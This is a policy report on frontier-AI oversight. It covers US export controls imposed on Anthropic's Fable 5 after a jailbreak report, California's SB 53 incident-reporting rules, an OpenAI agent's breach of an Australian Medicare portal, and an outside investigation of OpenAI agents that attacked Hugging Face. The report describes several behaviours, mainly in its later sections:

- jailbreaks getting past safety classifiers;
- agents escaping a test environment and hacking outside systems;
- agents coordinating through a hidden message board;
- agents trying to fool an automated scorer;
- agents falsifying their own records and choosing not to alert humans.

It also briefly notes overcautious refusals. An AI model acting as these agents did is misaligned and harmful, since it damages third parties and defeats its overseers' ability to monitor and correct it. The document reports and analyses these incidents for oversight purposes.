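Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national inside the United States. It left American citizens free to use them. US export law counts sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as a "deemed export", even if neither the person nor the technology leaves the country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that this treats access to an AI model like access to secret technical knowledge. A French engineer using Fable 5 in San Francisco would have counted as receiving an export, and so would Anthropic's own foreign employees.

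The directive took effect at once, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by shutting out everyone. Defense One (2026) reports that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions.

Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the authority to do this. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The legal basis was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order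 was on "very shaky legal ground", because these powers weren't designed for a public service whose users never receive a copy of the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter targeted the model itself, although users receive only its answers, and that the department has previously said that potential access to technology is not the same as its release.

### What each side knew

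eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded users could remove the guardrails. If so, officials had a specialist technical judgement before they acted, but they did not share it with Anthropic. Anthropic says that the letter contained no specifics about the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence, so it had to infer which report had prompted the directive.

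On 12 June, Anthropic described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its statement of 30 June, mentioned the code and reported the results of Anthropic's own tests. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

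Amazon's method gave an attacker nothing new, according to those results. They are the strongest evidence against the directive, but they come from the company that most wanted it lifted. Someone else could repeat the tests fairly easily with Amazon's report, but very few people had it.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the document. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seemed to be the only outside expert to have done so, and that the researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work. She has the relevant expertise, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the document, so her review is less independent than Anderljung and colleagues ask for.

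Many of her colleagues signed an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led the effort. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures within days. The signatories call Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They argue that Chinese models are only months behind, so the controls would take a tool away from defenders while attackers kept their own. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they also complained that Fable 5's safeguards were so sensitive that security staff joked about them on launch day.

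According to Moussouris, these colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. Their letter is therefore poor evidence of what Amazon found, though it is good evidence of what rival models can do. Some security professionals also criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

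### The government's security case

Officials had seen what Mythos, the technology underlying Fable 5, could do. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, the day of Jassy's call, Senator Mark Warner said, citing the head of the NSA, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, KIRO 7 reports. He was referring to an authorised test under Project Glasswing. An official later told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*. Even this milder account explains the alarm, because a jailbreak of Fable 5 that exposed the full abilities of Mythos might make them available to anyone with an account.

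Unnamed sources gave two further reasons. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

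Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of acting so quickly. If foreigners might be obtaining a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later. The same argument from irreversible harm supports a veto in general. It justifies a pause of a few days while specialists test the claim, but is a weaker defence of one lasting two and a half weeks, particularly if the specialists had already reported.

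The government's reasons also called for different remedies: Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, closing the account would deal with a suspicious customer, and only the government could secure its own networks. Reporters who saw Lutnick's later letters say he cited Anthropic's safeguards and promises, but they do not report him saying whether the classified systems had become safer.

### The fix and the terms of return

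Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick removed the licence requirement on 26 June for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when he lifted them for both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

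Meanwhile, Anthropic had built a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks any that look dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety around the harmful ones. It believed Amazon's method had got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin. The company distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

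The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not show how well the model would resist other techniques. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed", which was wrong for this technique. She also correctly predicted that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders.

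The problem could be fixed, which partly supports the officials' complaint that Anthropic had dismissed it. But the fix took about two weeks, so the company could have met the 90-minute deadline on 12 June only by withdrawing the model.

Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The Commerce Department's own testers apparently thought highly of the safeguards that had led it to shut the model down. But strong safeguards may still be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model, and this account of the testers' view comes from Anthropic. Outsiders may have trouble checking it. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, mentions reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test findings.

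Lutnick attached three conditions to the models' return, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic must look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with the tests.
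- It will tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continues nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The promises give the government much more information and a better chance to object before a release, but they do not commit either party to telling the public what the tests find.

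### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a four-criterion scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. The first two criteria concern what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble in practice. The table applies them to Amazon's report, using illustrative scores that do not come from Anthropic.

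| Criterion | Question | Illustrative score for Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools? | Low: weaker models produced the same results |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | Low: it unlocked one borderline type of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns it into an attack? | Low to medium: the researchers needed several manual steps |
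| Discoverability | How easily can other people obtain the technique? | High: public descriptions appeared within days |

Anthropic's outline has no rule for combining the scores, but the low capability gain should count most here. Even an easy, well-known method poses little danger if it only lets people do what they can already do.

The result changes if the NSA's reported conclusion is correct. A method that removes Fable 5's guardrails and exposes the abilities of Mythos would score high on capability gain and probably on breadth. If it were also easy to discover, that would be an emergency. The dispute between Anthropic and the government is therefore mostly about the first two rows, and an experiment could largely settle it. Testers would use Amazon's technique on Fable 5 for a range of attacks, give the same tasks to weaker models, and compare the results.

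The scale has weaknesses, starting with the fact that the companies drafting it make the products it would be used to judge. It also doesn't measure how well defended the likely targets are, which was the concern of the official who wanted government systems strengthened first. Finally, because capability gain depends on what other tools can do, a jailbreak's score will fall as every company's models get better at hacking, even if the harm it makes possible stays the same.

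### Power without a published standard

Anthropic lost two of its products on the night of 12 June, but its statement that night still supported giving officials the power to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic also has an interest in rules that bind its competitors equally, and Sacks has long accused it of using fear to win regulation that suits it.

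The directive may have been justified. Mythos is a powerful hacking tool, the NSA may have seen something that Anthropic missed, and governments sometimes have to act before they are certain. But no published rule set out how dangerous a model had to be, how much proof officials needed or how a company could respond. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but an anonymous remark is a poor way to set even a rough threshold.

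Without a standard to compare the decision with, its motive was open to suspicion. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon over military use of its models. Warner, who favours strict oversight of AI, pointed to the administration's open hostility to the company and asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the controls. Sacks denied any connection. Neither Warner nor Sacks can show whether the decision was a punishment. Nor can anyone show whether Amazon and the five other companies that called officials did so for commercial reasons, as some of them may have.

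People outside the United States had even less say. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but British hospitals, companies and researchers lost the model along with everyone else, as the MP Al Carns complained. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason to build their own systems.

Conner also wants a law on temporary restrictions. It could let officials suspend a model at once but require them to give the developer their evidence in confidence. The suspension would end after a fixed number of days unless an independent reviewer with security clearance agreed that the danger was real. Fable 5 would probably still have gone offline on 12 June, but Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove, and the government would have had to say whether it was waiting for a better classifier or for its own networks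 to become safer.

On 3 August, Warner and four other senators sent the administration nine requests in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They asked what standards and legal powers such restrictions rest on, which officials are responsible, whether independent experts have any role, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability or an unacceptable capability. They argued that customers who cannot predict when an American model will become unavailable may choose a Chinese one. In September, a coalition that included Public Citizen and the R Street Institute addressed secrecy in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

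Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Five weeks later, the senators were still asking what would count as grounds for doing so.

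## California's disclosure law and a test of its incident reporting

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required frontier developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report the most serious incidents to the state. It does not give the state power to stop a release. The reporting threshold is very high. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, but on the known facts, the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

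### From a veto to "trust but verify"

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked three scholars to lead a study of what California should do instead. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. The report offered principles, which it summed up as "trust but verify", and took no position on any particular bill.

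Developers know far more than officials about how their models work, so under this approach the state lets them design their own safeguards. In return, they must disclose enough for others to check whether those safeguards are adequate. To support this checking, Bommasani and colleagues recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outsiders who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release.

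Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow these recommendations, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 statement from his office. Newsom signed the bill that September. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 leaves out several provisions of SB 1047, including yearly outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the ability to shut a model down completely, and fines set as a share of computing costs.

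SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It has no safe harbour for outside testers and doesn't require companies to use them. A large developer only has to describe its approach to outside evaluation and state how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model, so it could lawfully report that they took no part.

### What the public gets

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Many of the duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large developers.

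Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

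A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company chooses what to promise on each topic and must then keep its promises. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

These frameworks are most useful to civil society groups, because the groups can compare what a company promised with what it did. Legislators can compare companies' danger thresholds and write the better ones into law. They are of little help to someone choosing a chatbot.

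Customers get more from the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report gives the company's contact details and states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, so a hospital, for example, can check whether the model suits its purpose. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Researchers can use these summaries to ask why a company tested for one danger and not another. An ordinary system card meets the requirement if it contains all the required information.

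Companies may black out trade secrets and security details if they explain what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They do not have to publish a transparency report for models they keep internal, because under SB 53 a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party.

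### What only the state sees

For models used internally, SB 53 requires confidential reports instead of public ones. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Those officials could notice that several companies were reporting the same weakness, or warn the governor about a dangerous trend. But the law gives them no power to test the models or inspect the companies, so they cannot easily judge how careful an assessment was.

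Incident reports go to the same office. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is only required to review the companies' reports.

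Emergency officials could use a prompt report to limit the damage, and policymakers could use several reports to see where the law needs to change. The office or the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or relevant state agencies. Californians cannot obtain them, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed. The account must combine the details and leave out the companies' names, so it will help outsiders learn how often incidents happen but not which companies were involved.

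### Whistleblowers and penalties

An employee might know that a confidential summary is wrong. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, if the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

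These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer in another team who happens to find a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who reports a problem to a journalist or to an organisation harmed by a model.

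Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to publish and report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a "large" developer's revenue. A company could owe more for breaking several duties, and it might lose customers if it were publicly found to have misled people. Even so, the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch.

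### The first year

Outsiders cannot find out how many incidents developers reported to California in 2026, or what they wrote about their internal models. But the published documents led to a dispute within six weeks of the law taking effect.

In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own *Preparedness Framework*, and therefore SB 53. The framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

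OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It also admitted having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relying on proxy tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

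OpenAI's timing weakens its defence, since it explained the rule in a document released with the model and could have amended the framework first. Under SB 53, a company is not liable for a false statement about its compliance if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable, but there is no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

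The allegation may never lead to a ruling or penalty, and none is publicly known so far. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, so the Midas Project can only keep asking the office to act.

In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

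California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, but not SB 53, the state's new AI law. California could therefore pursue OpenAI without relying on that law, though only after the attack had become public.

The fullest review of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It calls the law "a critical first step" and says California still needs to expand its capacity to evaluate models and companies' claims about them, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and begin preparing for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely and might improve very quickly.

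Ziosi and colleagues are sympathetic critics. Scott Singer, the lead writer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report on which the law drew. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report, helped write this paper and has since joined Anthropic. Given these ties, their praise for the general approach is unsurprising, but their doubts about incident reporting deserve more weight. The Australian case supports those doubts.

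### What happened to the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent was running on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

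Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had documented it by 12 August. The company waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

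According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed, but OpenAI held the records of what its agent had done.

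Some of the delay occurred on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

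### The breach under California's definition

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, resulting in death or injury.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Nobody stole or altered OpenAI's, and the breach injured nobody.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agent's behaviour resembles one kind that the law lists, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the harm has to reach the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Reading some files and leaving a small one behind comes nowhere near it.
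- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agent, but again there was no injury.
- **Deception of the developer.** The model must use deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It must also do this outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

The deception clause comes closest to covering the breach, since it requires no injury. The exception for tests probably would not have applied, because the agent was doing ordinary research. But the published accounts describe the agent exploiting Services Australia's server and don't suggest that it deceived OpenAI, so the breach was probably not reportable. The logs might contain evidence of deception, but OpenAI holds them and would itself decide whether that evidence met the definition.

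The law also may not have covered this model. Internal use does not exempt it, because the state's incident form must include a question about such use. But a model counts as a frontier model only once its training has used enough computing power. OpenAI says the breach happened during training, and it has not published how much computing power the model had used by then.

Even if the breach had been reportable, Australia would have gained little. The 15 days run from discovery, so OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The office could then have told the federal government, but SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those the office may send reports to. The law does not require a developer to warn the victim. No reporting deadline could have helped during the first seven or eight weeks either, because OpenAI had not yet noticed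 what its agent had done.

### The breach under the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets shorter deadlines. Developers, including OpenAI, sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

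The portal kept working, so the two-day limit would not apply. The five-day limit fits better, because the Code counts cyberattacks as cybersecurity breaches and does not require anyone to be hurt. OpenAI might still dispute that this breach was serious, given how little the agent took. It could also argue that the Code did not cover an experimental model that had never been on the European market and had broken into a system on the other side of the world. If the duty did apply, the AI Office would have known by about 17 August.

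| Date in 2026 | What happened, or what a rule would have required |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| About 17 August | EU Code: deadline to tell the AI Office, if the breach was covered |
| About 27 August | SB 53: deadline to tell California, if the breach was covered |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
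| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 23 September | Albanese tells the public |

In the best case, officials in Brussels would have known about the security hole in an Australian server more than three weeks before the people who could fix it. They could have passed on the warning, but Australia would have depended on their goodwill.

OpenAI itself has proposed a wider definition. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The Medicare breach would very probably have met that definition. OpenAI published the request on 21 August, at least nine days after its security team had documented the breach and almost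 three weeks before it told Australia about it.

The amendment would close the gap in the definition but would not settle who is told about an incident. A simple addition would require companies to warn the victim promptly, as data-breach laws in many places already do. Companies might object that an early warning could be wrong or could reveal a vulnerability before it is fixed. Warning the affected organisation privately would avoid most of that danger.

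Australia got its explanation from OpenAI through political pressure. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's response to it. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that OpenAI had since been constructive and open. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, where he said the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and gained a new argument for the AI safety law it hopes to introduce in 2027.

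### New York, Illinois and Europe's outside evaluators

New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027. The reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but it will apply only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident.

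Illinois went further on verification. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. California had dropped a similar requirement with SB 1047. The audits give regulators and civil society a second opinion on whether a company kept its promises. But the company hires its own auditor, which was part of the problem at Enron, and a compliance audit doesn't establish whether the promises were adequate. METR's reviews of Anthropic illustrate how auditors could examine a safety claim itself.

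The EU Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models, with exceptions, for instance if a company has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. The AI Office can use the results to see whether the developer's own tests missed something. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. An evaluator who tests a model before its release might not have caught the Medicare agent, which did its damage during training. An auditor who asked how OpenAI monitored its agents would have had a better chance of catching it, if the audit came at the right time.

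### The paperwork objection

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 requires very little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company can satisfy such a law with a vague plan, because a vague plan contains few specific commitments to break. The law may even encourage vagueness. OpenAI got into trouble in February because its framework named safeguards for a particular level of risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to be less specific next time. Companies would then produce more documents each year, and auditors would certify that the companies had followed them, without any model becoming safer.

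One reply is that the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework that it was legally bound to follow. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked mainly embarrassment. Because the plans are public, critics can also compare a vague one with a rival's more precise one. California can still influence how much detail it expects, which Ziosi and colleagues consider one of the important choices in implementing the law. They add that lawmakers risk making bad rules if they act early and acting after the harm if they wait. Disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for the next law.

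This reply is convincing for documents that the public can read, provided that the attorney general is willing to go to court over them. It is less convincing for the internal-use summaries, which only a few officials receive and cannot easily check. For incidents, California requires too little paperwork. A one-page notice in August would have been enough to alert Services Australia to the security hole in its server.

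## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' records at its offices and publish what they found. About five weeks after their report came out, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its own safety researchers, including the outside researchers' technical contact.

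### What the agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. Each task is a kind of capture-the-flag challenge in which the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to get hidden data, called the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in a closed environment with some safeguards off to test their full ability.

Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service meant only for installing software. They also got onto the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they worked their way into Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

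Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems, and told the public on 21 July.

### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their 2026 paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, details the terms of their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, although the original plan was a single two-day visit. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, worth about $400,000.

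OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' first message boards, which appeared during training in May, and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Within that period the investigators had seven questions to answer:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
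- whether they worked together
- whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. The investigators also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It cut some details of how the main model was trained and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators could say publicly whether they thought anything important was missing. They state on the first page that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

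The investigators acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this concern influenced some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims.

The investigators from METR and Redwood could not query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not put the same model back in the situation, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently. Järviniemi and colleagues were able to run this kind of experiment with Mythos 5 after the British incident. The METR and Redwood team also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for each set of data.

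### How the full data arrived

On the first visit the investigators received about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and later about 200 more. They received the complete message board, about 1.2 million entries, late on the last day. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take much longer. The investigators agreed on condition that their report described the gaps.

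On the second visit, they measured the gaps in the transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

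After seeing a draft that described this problem, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. When they repeated the test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that posted them, and six of the other seven to a likely author.

The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the additional data, that agents had falsified parts of their own records. A report based on the two days OpenAI originally offered would have missed this, and its readers could not have detected the omission.

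### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators describe a large joint project in which some agents handed out assignments and others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, 26 August, does not give a total for either group, so someone who read only that report might have thought that just a few agents misbehaved.

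The two reports also explain the attack differently. OpenAI treats it mainly as an attempt to find or steal answers. The outside investigators think most agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It judged that about 60 were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If they are right about the scorer, most agents were trying to defeat the check on their work, which is more worrying than copying an answer.

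Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI was not running such a check. As far as the investigators could tell, an agent could have submitted its flag on the first night and passed, so the agents did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended byproduct of their efforts to solve the tasks. The transcripts show that the agents often recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

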